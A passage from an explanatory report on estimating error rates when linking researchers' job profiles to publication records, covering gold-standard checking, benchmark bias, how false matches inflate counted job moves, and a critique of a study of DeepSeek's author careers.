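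A tracker can still use an agent to find possible moves quickly. Asking the agent the same question several times and combining the results would find some moves a single run misses. It would also add more errors, so someone would still have to check each row against the original report or the person's own announcement.

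## Measuring how often the matches are wrong

To get an error rate, a tracker has to draw matches at random and check whether each one is right. The checked matches then serve as its gold standard. Complaints about OpenAlex from Augustyn and other users show that errors exist, but they don't give a rate, because people post about the mistakes they happen to notice.

### Building a gold standard

For a tracker of lab staff, the work might go like this:

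1. Save a copy of all the links and draw a few hundred at random.
2. Give each link to two people who work separately and look for a CV, thesis or personal page that covers both the job and the paper.
3. Have each person answer "same person", "different people" or "cannot tell".
4. Send disagreements to someone who hasn't seen the first two answers.

*How Well Do Automated Linking Methods Perform?* (Bailey, Cole and colleagues, 2020) describes an unusually careful version, which the researchers used to link American birth certificates to the 1940 census. Two reviewers examined each case, and three new ones took over if the first two disagreed. Reviewers trained for about 30 hours, had to closely match an answer key before they started, and received test batches at least once a week.

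When a program and the reviewers chose different people, the team held what it called a "police line-up". Two people saw the program's choice, the original reviewers' choice and other close candidates, and could accept or reject any of them. A lab tracker could do the same by showing a job profile next to five author records with similar names. This is safer than asking whether one proposed link is correct, because if 97 percent of links are right, two bored checkers who approve everything will agree every time and find no errors.

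Checkers also need evidence that the program didn't have. *Automated Linking of Historical Data* (Abramitzky, Boustan and colleagues, 2019) compared several ways of linking Union Army veterans to the 1900 census. When people used only names, ages and birthplaces, about 25 percent of their links disagreed with those of researchers who had extra information.

Many lab engineers have no personal page, so "cannot tell" will be a common answer. Suppose 9 out of 300 links are wrong and 30 are unclear. The error rate is 3 percent if all the unclear links are right and 13 percent if they are all wrong. Leaving out the unclear links gives 3.3 percent, but this is only accurate if the program makes errors at the same rate for people with little public information, who are probably the hardest to match.

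Publishing the whole range is better. *Behind the Paper Explosion* does this for a different question, whether authors new to arXiv in 2024 had already published in computer science. Among those the researchers could trace in dblp, 43.8 percent had. The share falls to 38.1 percent if all the untraceable authors were newcomers and rises to 51.0 percent if all of them had published before.

### How many links to check

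Suppose the checkers settle all 300 links and find 9 errors. The estimated error rate is 3 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 1.6 to 5.6 percent. The interval allows for luck in which links the tracker happened to draw. One standard formula for it, the Wilson interval, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of errors (0.03), n is the number of links checked (300), and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. Finding 30 errors in 1,000 links would narrow the range to between 2.1 and 4.3 percent, so checking a little over three times as many links roughly halves the uncertainty. Even if 1 percent of all links were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain no errors about 5 percent of the time.

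The formula doesn't allow for mistakes by the checkers. Genealogists at Brigham Young University retraced some of the people in Bailey and colleagues' data and disagreed with 16 of 241 links. Using that check and a comparison with online family trees, Bailey and colleagues estimated that about 3.9 percent of the links in their own hand-made data were false. Hand-made data with that many errors couldn't show whether a tracker's program had an error rate of 1 percent or 3 percent.

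A simple random sample also contains few of the links that are most likely to be wrong. In the invented example below, a tenth of the tracker's 10,000 links involve common names. The tracker checks 150 of those links and 150 of the rest.

| | All links | Checked | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common names | 1,000 | 150 | 15 | 10% |
| Other names | 9,000 | 150 | 3 | 2% |

Adding up the errors gives 18 out of 300, or 6 percent, which is too high because common names make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the full set. Weighting each group's error rate by its real share gives 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2, or 2.8 percent. This estimate is slightly less certain than one from a simple random sample of 300, but that sample would have included only about 30 common names, with perhaps three errors among them.

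Links that imply a move between employers need a larger sample for the same reason. If they make up 4 percent of all links, a random sample of 300 would include about 12. One wrong link can add a false move to the results, so anyone who publishes moves should check a few hundred of these links separately.

If the tracker uses the checked links to choose its threshold, it needs a fresh sample to measure the error rate. The threshold may fit those links better than others, so reusing them could make the error rate look too low.

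### Why missed matches are harder to count

A tracker can estimate precision just by checking links it has already made, but recall also depends on the links it missed, which no table lists. In the earlier hypothetical comparison of Zeki's staff with the NeurIPS authors, only about one pair in 268,000 was a true match, so a random sample of 300 pairs would almost certainly contain none.

Starting with people and looking for all their records is more practical. *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms* (Binette, York and colleagues, 2022) did this for PatentsView, a public database that groups American patents by inventor. Patent applications have no standard ID for inventors, who also change employers and spell their names differently.

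The team drew 100 inventors at random, with each inventor's chance of selection proportional to their number of patents. Two staff members worked through the list independently. They started with the patents PatentsView had assigned to each inventor, removed any that belonged to someone else, and searched for missing ones under similar names. When they found no errors, they assumed the database was right, so the team warns that its results may be slightly too favourable.

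A lab tracker could draw 100 contributors from a model report and look for their job profiles by hand. If 90 have profiles and the tracker had already linked 70 of those to the right person, its recall is 78 percent (95 percent interval, 68 to 85 percent). This estimate would apply only to people the lab credits in its reports, and it would be too high if the tracker had used the same report to find profiles.

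The ten contributors without a profile don't count as missed matches, because there was nothing to link them to. Some studies do count people who have no record to link. Bailey and colleagues report that automated methods missed 63 to 79 percent of their sample, but that includes people who had died or emigrated before the census, so those figures can't be compared directly with a lab tracker's miss rate (one minus recall).

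### Why benchmark scores are too high

Many developers test a matching program on a benchmark, a ready-made set of records with known answers. PatentsView had nearly perfect precision and recall on its benchmarks, but its data team saw more errors in the full database. To find out why, Binette and colleagues ran a small experiment in which they knew the true precision was 52 percent. Estimates from samples of people were usually close to 100 percent and never below 80 percent.

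A benchmark overstates precision because it leaves out most of the people whom the program could confuse with one another. Suppose a database contains 1,000 correct links and 1,000 false ones, so its precision is 50 percent. A benchmark takes one person in ten, with all of that person's records. It keeps about 100 of the correct links, because both records in a correct link belong to the same person. A false link joins two different people, and the chance that both are in the benchmark is one in 100, so about 10 false links remain. Precision on the benchmark is 100 / 110, or 91 percent. With one person in a hundred, it would be 99 percent.

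Binette and colleagues correct for this by running the program on the whole database and counting links from the sampled people to anyone outside the sample as well. Each false link counts as half for each sampled person it touches, because it could enter the sample through either of two people. In the example, the sampled people have 100 correct links and about 200 links to someone else's records, which count as 100 false links. The corrected precision is 100 / (100 + 100), or 50 percent, which matches the true precision.

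In one of the team's simulations, 10 percent of patent records were under the wrong inventor. The usual method overstated precision by almost 20 percentage points, while the corrected estimates averaged within half a point of the true value. A single estimate based on 100 inventors was still typically off by about four points. Recall needed much less correction, because a benchmark that includes a person also includes all the records the program should have joined for them.

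The corrected results for PatentsView itself were well below 100 percent.

| Gold standard | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 100 inventors, checked by the first staff member | 88% | 95% |
| The same inventors, checked by the second | 87% | 96% |
| 6,023 Israeli inventors, patents up to 1999 | 79% | 94% |
| 95 American inventors, patents up to 2010 | 91% | 91% |

The 88 percent is an estimate, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 81 to 95 percent. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of links made for each true link. That number is about 1.08 for the first staff member's results, so PatentsView made about 8 percent too many links.

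A tracker avoids this bias in its precision estimate if it checks a random sample of links from its finished database. The bias arises when the tracker relies on a score from a small benchmark, including one from a dataset's seller.

### Pairs and people

All of these scores count pairs of records, which gives prolific authors a lot of weight. Someone with n records accounts for n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If a data set contains one researcher with 20 papers and nine engineers with one paper and one job profile each, the researcher accounts for 190 pairs and each engineer for one. A program that groups the researcher's papers correctly but fails to link any of the engineers' papers to their profiles would have a recall of 190 / 199, or 95 percent, despite getting only one of the ten people right.

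Large merged profiles have a similar effect on precision. Merging two authors with 20 papers each creates 400 false pairs, while merging two authors with one paper each creates only one. Binette and colleagues mention this weakness, and *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems* (2024) applies an approach based on whole entities, such as inventors, to the PatentsView data.

For lab staff, the share of people whose whole career is correct is probably more useful than a score for pairs. It is also stricter, since one wrong job makes the whole career count as wrong. A tracker can publish both measures if it labels each one.

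### Error rates for Chinese, American and European researchers

In *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, Zhao and Chen (2025) tested the author IDs in OpenAlex and in the database of Clarivate, the company that runs Web of Science. They selected 900 scholars from each of China, the United States and Europe. All were corresponding authors of papers published in leading journals between 2019 and 2023, in the life sciences, mathematics and physics, or information and electronics.

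| | China | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholars with several Clarivate IDs | 147 | 104 | 104 |
| Scholars with no Clarivate ID | 30 | 14 | 9 |
| Clarivate IDs shared by several scholars | 40 | 5 | 171 |
| Scholars with several OpenAlex IDs | 87 | 54 | Not reported |
| Scholars with no OpenAlex ID | 72 | 108 | Not reported |

Split profiles were more common for the Chinese scholars in both databases. In OpenAlex, almost 10 percent of them had several IDs, compared with 6 percent of the Americans. But more Americans had no OpenAlex ID.

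Clarivate's precision varied more for Chinese scholars with few papers. Zhao and Chen attribute this to names in pinyin, particularly two-character ones. They also found that OpenAlex's precision was fairly low in all three regions. In one case, the papers under a single Chinese name came from three unrelated sets of institutions, so they probably belonged to three people.

The 171 shared IDs in Europe are harder to explain. If common Chinese names were the main cause of merged profiles, China should have the highest number. Zhao and Chen don't discuss the European figure, and it could come from mistakes in their labels.

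Those labels are the main weakness of the test. Language-model agents with web search decided which papers belonged to each scholar. Zhao and Chen call the agents highly effective, but don't report how often they agreed with human checkers. Zhao and Chen also excluded email addresses for which the search found nothing, so the sample favours people who are easy to find online. Since language models also make mistakes with common names, some of the apparent database errors may be labelling errors, and the agents may have missed some real database errors.

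The test also found a problem with dates. Of 463 papers examined more closely, 162 had a different publication year in OpenAlex than in Clarivate, and other databases supported Clarivate. A tracker that dates moves by papers could put some moves in the wrong year even when it has the right person.

### A dispute over American census records

Economic historians have compared matching methods more thoroughly than anyone has for AI staff. Bailey and colleagues tested several by matching the birth certificates of 42,869 boys from Ohio and North Carolina to the 1940 census. Each method used only name, age and state of birth, about as little information as a lab tracker often has.

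| Method | Boys linked | Links that reviewers rejected | Boys linked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommon names only | 28% | 25% | 21% |
| Any name with a single closest match | About 40% | 32% | About 28% |
| Trained model, weights from other data | 52% | 34% | 34% |
| Trained model, weights from this data | 52% | 29% | 37% |
| EM, loose threshold | 46% | 37% | 29% |
| EM, strict threshold | 28% | 15% | 24% |

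The strict threshold for EM, the method that learns without labelled pairs, cut the share of rejected links by more than half. It also reduced the share of boys linked correctly from 29 to 24 percent. Allowing more common names sharply increased false links, and including people with identical names, ages and birthplaces raised error rates by another 55 to 79 percent.

With nearly every method, false links were more common for boys whose parents had shorter names, and shorter names tended to go with lower income and less schooling. The error rate for a particular group can therefore be much higher than the overall rate, so a lab tracker should report the error rate for common Chinese names separately.

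Abramitzky and colleagues, who developed most of the methods in the table, think automated matching works better than this. Their links agreed with those made by people building online family trees more than 95 percent of the time, which implies a false match rate below 5 percent. They also argue that Bailey and colleagues trusted human reviewers too much, because when a program and a reviewer disagreed, the reviewer could have chosen the wrong person or missed a correct link that the program found.

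The police line-up partly answers this objection, because reviewers could change their minds and accept the program's choice. But they still had little more than names, ages and birthplaces to go on. Bailey and colleagues' test on artificial data is harder to dismiss. They added spelling and age errors to real records, so they knew every correct match, and found that between 11 and 33 percent of the links were false. Those rates depend on how realistic the added errors were.

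The two teams' results are much closer for the Union Army veterans. Bailey and colleagues found error rates of 10 to 24 percent, and Abramitzky and colleagues found about 5 to 30 percent, depending on the method and its settings. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the choice of benchmark. The family-tree test covers only people someone has researched, and it compares one full census with another.

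Abramitzky and colleagues explain why starting from a partial list, such as the army records, tends to produce more false matches. The same can happen with a lab roster. Suppose the roster includes one Wei Zhang, who has never published, and OpenAlex has one Wei Zhang in the same field, who works somewhere else. Each source has only one person with that name, so they look like a match. A complete list of people in the field would include both, and a careful program would leave them unmatched. Lab trackers usually start from a partial list, so the army records are probably a better guide to their error rates than the family trees.

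The teams also disagree about how much the errors matter. Bailey and colleagues found that linking problems weakened the estimated relationship between fathers' and sons' incomes by up to 29 percent, while Abramitzky and colleagues got similar estimates with every method they tried. A tracker can at least run several matching methods, as Abramitzky and colleagues recommend, and check whether its main result changes.

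### Comparing the roster with an official headcount

Checking individual links doesn't show how many staff are missing from the roster. To estimate that, a tracker can compare its total with a figure that the employer has to publish. A company must file a registration statement before selling shares to the public in the United States, and Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026. The filing gives about 5,300 employees on 30 September, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

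Those two figures imply growth of about 170 percent a year, reasonably close to Zeki's 152 percent for research and engineering staff. The comparison doesn't test Zeki's headcount, though, because the filing also covers sales, legal and other staff. Research may have grown more slowly than the rest of the company.

For a direct test, the tracker needs its own count of all employees. Suppose it finds 4,900 profiles that list Anthropic as the current employer on 30 September, which is 92 percent of the official total. If a random sample shows that 12 percent of the profiles belong to former staff, contractors or fake accounts, only about 4,310 belong to current employees. The roster would then cover 81 percent of the staff, and the comparison with the official total would have missed almost 600 wrong entries.

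The dates have to match closely because Anthropic is growing so fast. At a steady growth rate, it would have had about 4,880 employees at the end of August, so a perfect roster from that date would look 8 percent too small next to the September figure.

Even a correct total is weak evidence that the links are right, because merged and split profiles can cancel out, as they did in the Wei Zhang example. *Behind the Paper Explosion* found that cleaning and resolving names in the arXiv data changed the number of computer-science authors in 2025 by only 1.4 percent from the raw-name count.

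Google DeepMind's British accounts allow a similar check, but they give the average headcount over the year. If the tracker's British roster grew steadily from 1,000 to 1,400 people over the year, the figure to compare with the official one is about 1,200. The tracker also has to leave out staff whom Google employs abroad or through another British company, and profiles often don't show which company employs someone.

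## How false matches become false moves

If 3 percent of a tracker's links are wrong, the error in its count of moves is usually much larger than 3 percent. Most people keep the same employer in any given year, but two strangers usually work for different employers, so joining their records nearly always creates a false move.

### How a 3 percent error raises the move rate by half

Suppose a tracker follows 10,000 people for a year and links each person's record from the start of the year to one from the end. Suppose also that 5 percent of people actually change employer and 3 percent of the links are false. Of the 9,700 correct links, 485 show a real move. The other 300 links each join the records of two different people. If 90 percent of these show different employers, they add 270 moves that never happened. The tracker reports 755 moves, or 7.55 percent, and 36 percent of those moves are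 false.

The general formula is:

Observed move rate = (1 − e)t + eq

Here e is the share of links that are false (one minus precision), t is the true move rate, and q is the chance that a false match looks like a move. In the example, 0.97 × 5 percent plus 0.03 × 90 percent gives a measured move rate of 7.55 percent.

The value of q depends on the number and sizes of the employers. If false matches were drawn at random from the staff of ten employers of equal size, one in ten would have the right employer by chance, and q would be 0.9. With four equal employers, q would be 0.75.

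False matches add about the same number of moves whether real moves are common or rare, so they distort the count most where people seldom move. The table keeps e at 3 percent and q at 0.9.

| True move rate | Observed move rate | Share of observed moves that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.7% | 74% |
| 5% | 7.55% | 36% |
| 20% | 22.1% | 12% |

Shvadron and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared their emigration rules with job histories in ORCID. The rules worked better for graduates with East Asian names, who emigrate often, than for those with British names, who rarely do, even though East Asian names are harder to match. The team attributes this to rare events being hard to detect.

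The right value of e can also be higher than the error rate for a single link. If the tracker links a person to the January employer and the December employer separately, and each link has a 3 percent chance of being false, about 5.9 percent of careers contain at least one false link. The observed move rate then rises to 10 percent, twice the true rate. Longer careers give more chances for a false link. Shvadron and colleagues found higher emigration rates when they kept only graduates with many papers, and they think false links are part of the reason.

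### Rare corridors

A corridor is the set of moves from one named lab or country to another, and most corridors are small. Suppose only 10 of the 10,000 people (0.1 percent) really moved from one particular lab to another, and 10 percent of the false matches, or 30, fall in that corridor. The tracker would count about 40 moves, roughly four times the real number, and about three quarters of them would be false.

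That 10 percent is a pessimistic assumption. Ten equal employers have 90 corridors between them, so if errors were random, each would get only about 1 percent of the false matches. The corridor would then have about three false moves, or 24 percent of its total. But matching errors aren't random, and if two labs both employ many researchers with common Chinese names, a large share of the errors could fall between them.

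### Working back to the true rate

Rearranging the formula gives a correction:

t = (observed move rate − eq) / (1 − e)

The answer is only as accurate as the estimate of e. In the earlier gold-standard example, checkers found 9 errors in 300 links, which gave an interval of 1.6 to 5.6 percent for e. The table applies that interval to both examples.

| False-match rate | True rate if 7.55% seem to move | True rate if 0.397% seem to use the corridor |
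|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 6.2% | 0.24% |
| 3.0% | 5.0% | 0.10% |
| 5.6% | 2.7% | Below zero |

A rate can't be negative, so the last figure means false matches alone could explain the whole corridor, which becomes possible once e reaches about 4 percent. The overall rate depends less on q. With e at 3 percent, raising q from 0.7 to 1 lowers the corrected rate from 5.6 to 4.7 percent.

Checking the apparent moves directly is more efficient than checking links of all kinds. If checkers sampled 300 of the 755 apparent moves and found 108 false, the false share would be 36 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 31 to 42 percent. The true move rate would then be about 4.5 to 5.4 percent. Checking 300 links of all kinds takes the same work but leaves a range of 2.7 to 6.2 percent. Neither check finds real moves that the tracker missed.

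Correcting a whole table of moves between employers requires an error rate for each pair. *Confused about Careers?* (Carrillo-Tudela, Darougheh and Visschers, 2025) made the equivalent correction for occupations in American household surveys, where coders sometimes give a worker the wrong occupation. One wrong code between two right ones creates two false changes. After correction, the share of workers who changed occupation from one year to the next fell from 45 percent to about 20 percent. Among people who had changed employer, who really do switch occupation often, it fell less, from over 60 percent to about 50 percent.

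To correct for this, the team estimated how often workers in each occupation were wrongly recorded in each of the others, then worked out which true flows would produce the observed ones. The estimates came from a change in the surveys, after which people said whether their previous answer still applied instead of answering afresh each time.

In an invented example of how such errors affect the moves counted between labs, two labs have 1,000 staff each, and at each date false matches put 2 percent of each lab's people at the other lab.

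| | True moves | Observed moves |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A to lab B | 20 | 58 |
| Lab B to lab A | 10 | 48 |
| Net gain for lab B | 10 | 10 |

If lab A loses twice as many people to lab B as it gains, false moves in both directions can make the two flows look nearly equal. The net flow is still about right because the false moves mostly cancel out. They wouldn't cancel if errors were more common in one direction, which could easily happen between the United States and China because people who return often leave old profiles unchanged.

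A tracker covering ten labs would need 90 separate error rates, and a sample with nine errors is too small to estimate them. The tracker could more easily copy the change made to the surveys and keep each person's last confirmed employer until there is good evidence of a new one. That would prevent many false moves, but some real moves would be recorded late.

### Real moves that disappear

A program that treats a shared employer as evidence of a match tends to miss people who move. Suppose 5 percent of people move, and the program links 95 percent of those who stay but only 60 percent of those who move. The move rate among the people it links will be 3.2 percent, even if every link is correct.

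The missing people are more likely to have common names. In the earlier worked example, two records with different past employers had a 66 percent chance of matching if the name was rare, but only 2 percent if it was common. A tracker that used employers this way would lose most of the movers called Wei Zhang and keep many of those with unusual names.

Matching on employer also lowers q, because the people it wrongly matches will often share an employer. If q falls to 0.3 and e is still 3 percent, the observed rate is 4.0 percent. A tracker that corrected this figure using a q of 0.9 would get 1.4 percent, less than a third of the true rate.

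Comparing employers only for the same dates avoids much of this problem. To link records across a job change, the program can use details that stay the same, such as a thesis, a university degree or an ORCID iD. Checkers can then measure recall separately for people who moved and people who stayed.

If someone's records from two jobs are split between two profiles, a tracker that looks for moves within each profile will miss the change. In a tracker that compares rosters, a split profile can make one person seem to leave a lab and a stranger seem to join, even when the person never moved.

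Abowd and Vilhuber (2003), in *The Sensitivity of Economic Statistics to Coding Errors in Personal Identifiers*, measured this kind of error at the US Census Bureau, using California wage records from 1991 to 1999. If someone mistypes a worker's Social Security number for one quarter, the worker seems to leave and return, and another person seems to hold a job for just that quarter. Each such error adds two false arrivals and two false departures.

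They matched single-quarter gaps in job histories with single-quarter jobs that had similar names and pay. This closed gaps in more than 800,000 histories, just under 0.9 percent of the total. In the uncorrected industry figures, arrivals were nearly 2 percent too high and returns to a former employer nearly 6 percent too high, while end-of-quarter employment was only 0.3 percent too low. Small flows tended to have larger percentage errors. The method was cautious and left many errors in place, so the true bias was probably larger.

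Data firms try to fix split profiles before they count anyone. Revelio Labs' *RPLS Methodology* describes removing fake users and combining duplicate profiles as the first step. Combining duplicates prevents some false departures, but doing it too readily would create false matches.

### Patents compared with LinkedIn

Researchers have long used patents to follow inventors between companies, much as a lab tracker might use papers. Ge, Huang and Png (2016) tested this method in *Engineer/scientist careers*. They surveyed inventors, found that LinkedIn gave more accurate career histories than patents did, and then used LinkedIn as the standard for judging moves in the patent records.

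Patents produced 12 percent false positives (moves that LinkedIn didn't show) and 83 percent false negatives (moves that patents missed). If the second figure is a share of all the moves on LinkedIn, patents found about one move in six. A move can show up in patents only if the inventor files one at both companies, so anyone who stops patenting after a move will seem never to have left.

The choice of source also affected the conclusions. Ge and colleagues re-examined earlier findings about which engineers and scientists change jobs. Using LinkedIn data, they still found that inventors move more often in Silicon Valley than elsewhere, but other findings may depend on how researchers measure moves or choose their sample.

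LinkedIn also has errors, and this comparison would count some of them as errors in the patents. Still, the results suggest that a tracker relying on papers will have far more missed moves than false ones, at least if its matching is good. It would probably miss even more at frontier labs that publish little.

### Moves in the wrong year

Relying on papers can also put a real move in the wrong year. *Scientific mobility patterns of Indian researchers* (Siraj, Harikrishnan and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAlex to reconstruct the careers of 157,470 researchers who had worked in India. In one example, a researcher began a postdoctoral job in Seoul in 2014 but first appears there in the data in November 2015. A yearly table would put that move in 2015.

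Late profile edits can do the same. If a lab hires 120 people in December and they all update their profiles in February, dating the moves by the profile updates puts all 120 in the wrong year. Using the start dates fixes the year, but any count the tracker published in January will be too low.

Even the date of a profile change is uncertain, because data firms copy profiles only from time to time. Bloom, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Time Travel on Professional Profiles*, used Revelio data to study edits to American LinkedIn profiles. The median gap between copies was 60 days. They dated each edit to the middle of the gap and dropped gaps longer than four months, so that no date would be off by more than about 60 days.

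They also found that 19.7 percent of established users had rewritten the title or description of a job they had already left. The median edit came more than four years after the person left the job. The rate of these edits rose from 1.2 percent one year before a job change to 2.5 percent as the change approached.

People can add AI terms to old job descriptions, which can change who counts as an AI worker. According to Bloom and colleagues, using 2026 profiles to measure AI skills in 2022 would overstate them by around 30 percent. A tracker that searches old job descriptions for AI terms could therefore include people who added those terms later. Since people edit their profiles more when they are about to move, the tracker could also make AI workers seem more mobile than they are. Using copies of profiles saved each year would avoid the problem.

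### Using match probabilities in the count

Most trackers accept the best match for each person and treat it as certain. Suppose 50 profiles show a current job at lab B. For each profile, there is a 70 percent chance that the correct earlier record is from lab A and a 30 percent chance that it is from lab B. Accepting the best match every time gives 50 moves from A to B. Adding up the probabilities gives 35, which is a better estimate.

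The tracker can estimate how uncertain that figure is by drawing many plausible linkages. For each draw, a program picks one candidate per profile at random, choosing likelier candidates more often, and counts the resulting moves. In this example, about 95 percent of the counts would fall between 29 and 41. Each draw can also follow rules across the whole data set, such as allowing each record to belong to only one person.

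Both methods depend on accurate probabilities. If the program wrongly treats country and research field as independent evidence, every draw will repeat that mistake, and the range will be narrow but wrong.

People may also use a tracker to study who moves, for example whether researchers with more papers are more likely to leave. False matches usually make such relationships look weaker than they are. If 10 percent of links are false and join people at random, a real gap of 10 percentage points between two groups' departure rates will appear as a gap of about 9.

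In 2005, Partha Lahiri and Michael Larsen published a correction for the bias that false matches cause in regressions. Suppose a job profile shows that someone left a lab, and there is a 90 percent chance that it belongs to an author with 10 papers and a 10 percent chance that it belongs to one with two. An ordinary regression would use 10 papers. Their method uses the weighted average, 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 papers, and does the same for every other profile. If the probabilities are accurate, this removes the bias on average.

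The correction assumes that linking errors are unrelated to the outcome after controlling for the other variables in the regression. It can't make up for matching on employer, because that makes people who have moved harder to link.

### Requiring two sources

Another remedy is to count a move only if two independent sources show it. In the rare corridor, the tracker had about 10 real moves and 30 false ones. Suppose a second source shows half of the real moves, and wrongly shows a move in that corridor for 0.3 percent of people. Requiring both sources leaves about five real moves and almost no false ones. If the second source showed only one real move in six, as patents seem to, fewer than two real moves would remain.

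USC Information Sciences Institute's *Big Tech Inventor Mobility Leads to Higher Productivity*, a study of 1,340 inventors at five large technology companies, describes one such check. A researcher noticed that some inventors had begun filing patents under another company, looked up their work histories on LinkedIn, and found matching job changes. This is good evidence that those moves were real, but because the check started from patents, it couldn't find moves that don't appear in patent records.

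The two sources must also be independent. Siraj and colleagues counted a move only when the new institution appeared on two consecutive papers, which helps exclude short visits and one-off errors. But both papers come from the same OpenAlex profile. If that profile merges two people, the second person may well have two papers in a row, and the false move would pass the test. A job profile written by the researcher would be better confirmation.

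The two-source rule works better for listing confirmed moves than for estimating how often people move. It is more likely to count moves by people who publish or attract news coverage, so a lab whose staff do neither would seem to lose hardly anyone.

### Publishing a range

Shvadron and colleagues ran their emigration measure with strict and loose settings and used the results as upper and lower limits around their main estimate. The settings differ in how likely a link must be to be accepted and how many consecutive years of mostly foreign affiliations count as a move. The table's last column, recall divided by precision, shows how many emigrants each version would count for every 100 real ones.

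| Version | Minimum link probability | Years required | Precision | Recall | Emigrants counted per 100 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80% | 4 | 92.6% | 66.9% | 72 |
| Main | 70% | 2 | 85.4% | 80.5% | 94 |
| Loose | 50% | 1 | 75.2% | 86.8% | 115 |

The main version's total is only 6 percent too low, because the false and missed emigrants partly cancel out. A tracker could reasonably publish such a total, but the names behind it aren't a reliable list of people who left. Some of the errors come from visiting posts and missing affiliations, which better matching wouldn't fix.

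The range of results from strict to loose settings covers only the errors that those settings affect. If every version misses people who stop publishing, the true figure could lie outside the range. Sometimes a tracker can only put a limit on the true figure. Siraj and colleagues found that 73 percent of researchers who started in India and moved abroad had no recorded return. They treat this as an upper limit on permanent emigration, because some may have returned after their last paper or may still go back.

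## Checking a published study: the researchers behind DeepSeek

After DeepSeek's R1 model shook American markets in January 2025, many people wanted to know where the Chinese company had found its researchers. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, used affiliations recorded in OpenAlex to trace the careers of the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. They repeated the study in June 2026. Because DeepSeek's author lists are public, outsiders can check some of the results.

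### The two studies

The first study covered five papers with 223 authors. Zegart and Johnston found OpenAlex profiles for 211 of them and affiliations for 201. They collected affiliations back to 1989 and used scripts to trace each person's path between institutions and countries. Of the 49 authors with a US affiliation, 31 had spent only one year in the United States, nine two to four years, and nine five or more. Zegart and Johnston concluded that American institutions were training researchers who then took their skills back to China. Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025) presented the same findings to policymakers.

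The update added two papers. The table compares the original study with the figures that the Hoover Institution published for the update.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Any US affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Median citations | 249 | 681 |

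The percentages leave out authors with no known affiliation, who made up 10 percent of the total in 2025 and 24 percent in 2026. In the update, the home-trained share of the full list could be anywhere from 41 percent, if none of the 85 missing authors had worked only in China, to 65 percent, if all of them had, so the fall from 55.2 to 53.5 percent is too small to mean much.

In the update, 70.3 percent of the "internationally mobile" authors ended up in China, but it isn't clear who counts as mobile. It could be the 126 authors left after subtracting the 145 home-trained authors from 271, or the 80 authors with a US affiliation, but no whole number of people in either group comes to 70.3 percent.

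In the 2025 paper, Zegart and Johnston describe no check for merged profiles and don't explain how they chose between profiles when several people shared a name. The Hoover Institution's summary of the update mentions a stricter rule for including authors but not the problem of shared names. Zegart and Johnston don't appear to have published a correction or reply on this point.

### Who is on the author lists

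DeepSeek's author lists include people who aren't researchers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) sorts its 197 authors into three groups. By Zegart and Johnston's count, 148 worked only in research and engineering, 30 in data annotation, and 17 in business and compliance, while two appeared in more than one group. About a quarter of the authors had no research or engineering role. The R1 paper instead divides its authors into 18 core contributors and 176 others.

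DeepSeek has also changed whom it lists as authors. Its first paper named 86 authors and separately listed 53 people from the business, compliance, annotation and design teams. Forty of those 53 became authors on later papers, so this change accounts for some of the growth in the author pool.

These categories help find bad matches. A compliance officer may never have published research, so a long publication record under the same name probably belongs to someone else. Zegart and Johnston give one author as an example of a complicated scientific career, with moves from the United States to China, Hong Kong and back to the United States. The V3 report lists that name under business and compliance.

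Another 14 V3 authors appear only as initials and a surname, and several of the surnames, such as Li and Wang, are very common. A search for those names can't show which person is the DeepSeek author.

### Entries that other evidence contradicts

The clearest error concerns DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Zegart and Johnston place him in a group of researchers who moved back and forth between China and the United States. According to Fortune (2025), he enrolled at Zhejiang University at 17, finished a master's degree in 2010, started an investment firm in 2013 and co-founded the hedge fund High-Flyer in 2015. Exovera (2025) also lists Zhejiang University for both degrees. Neither biography mentions a job or degree in the United States. The American affiliations attributed to him almost certainly belong to someone else with the same name.

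The study is also wrong about where some authors were working. Zegart and Johnston put 30 of the 201 authors outside China in 2025, including 15 in the United States. But the V3 report marks authors who have left DeepSeek, and at least nine of the people the study describes as ending up abroad appear there without that mark. The R1 paper, released a month later, marks one of the nine as having left.

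Four of the nine supposedly never studied, trained or worked in China. The V3 report lists all four in research and engineering, so this can only be true if they worked for DeepSeek from abroad. They may well have studied abroad before joining. OpenAlex seems to have missed most authors' jobs at DeepSeek. In the 2025 data, Peking University had the most direct affiliations of any institution, with 20 authors, even though all 223 people had written papers for DeepSeek.

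A separate manual search contradicts several more of the career histories in Zegart and Johnston's study. College Towns' *Where Did the DeepSeek Team Go to University?* reports a search for the 18 core contributors to R1 on personal websites, LinkedIn, Google Scholar and similar pages. The search found degrees or universities for 12 of them, all in mainland China or Hong Kong. Zegart and Johnston give at least five of those 12 a US affiliation.

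For two of the five, the search results directly conflict with Zegart and Johnston's account. They describe one as starting a career in the United States, but College Towns found a bachelor's and a master's degree from Peking University. They describe the other as having stayed in the United States after training there, but College Towns found a doctorate from Peking University, and *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists this person as a core contributor who was still on the team. The other three could have visited American universities without taking a degree.

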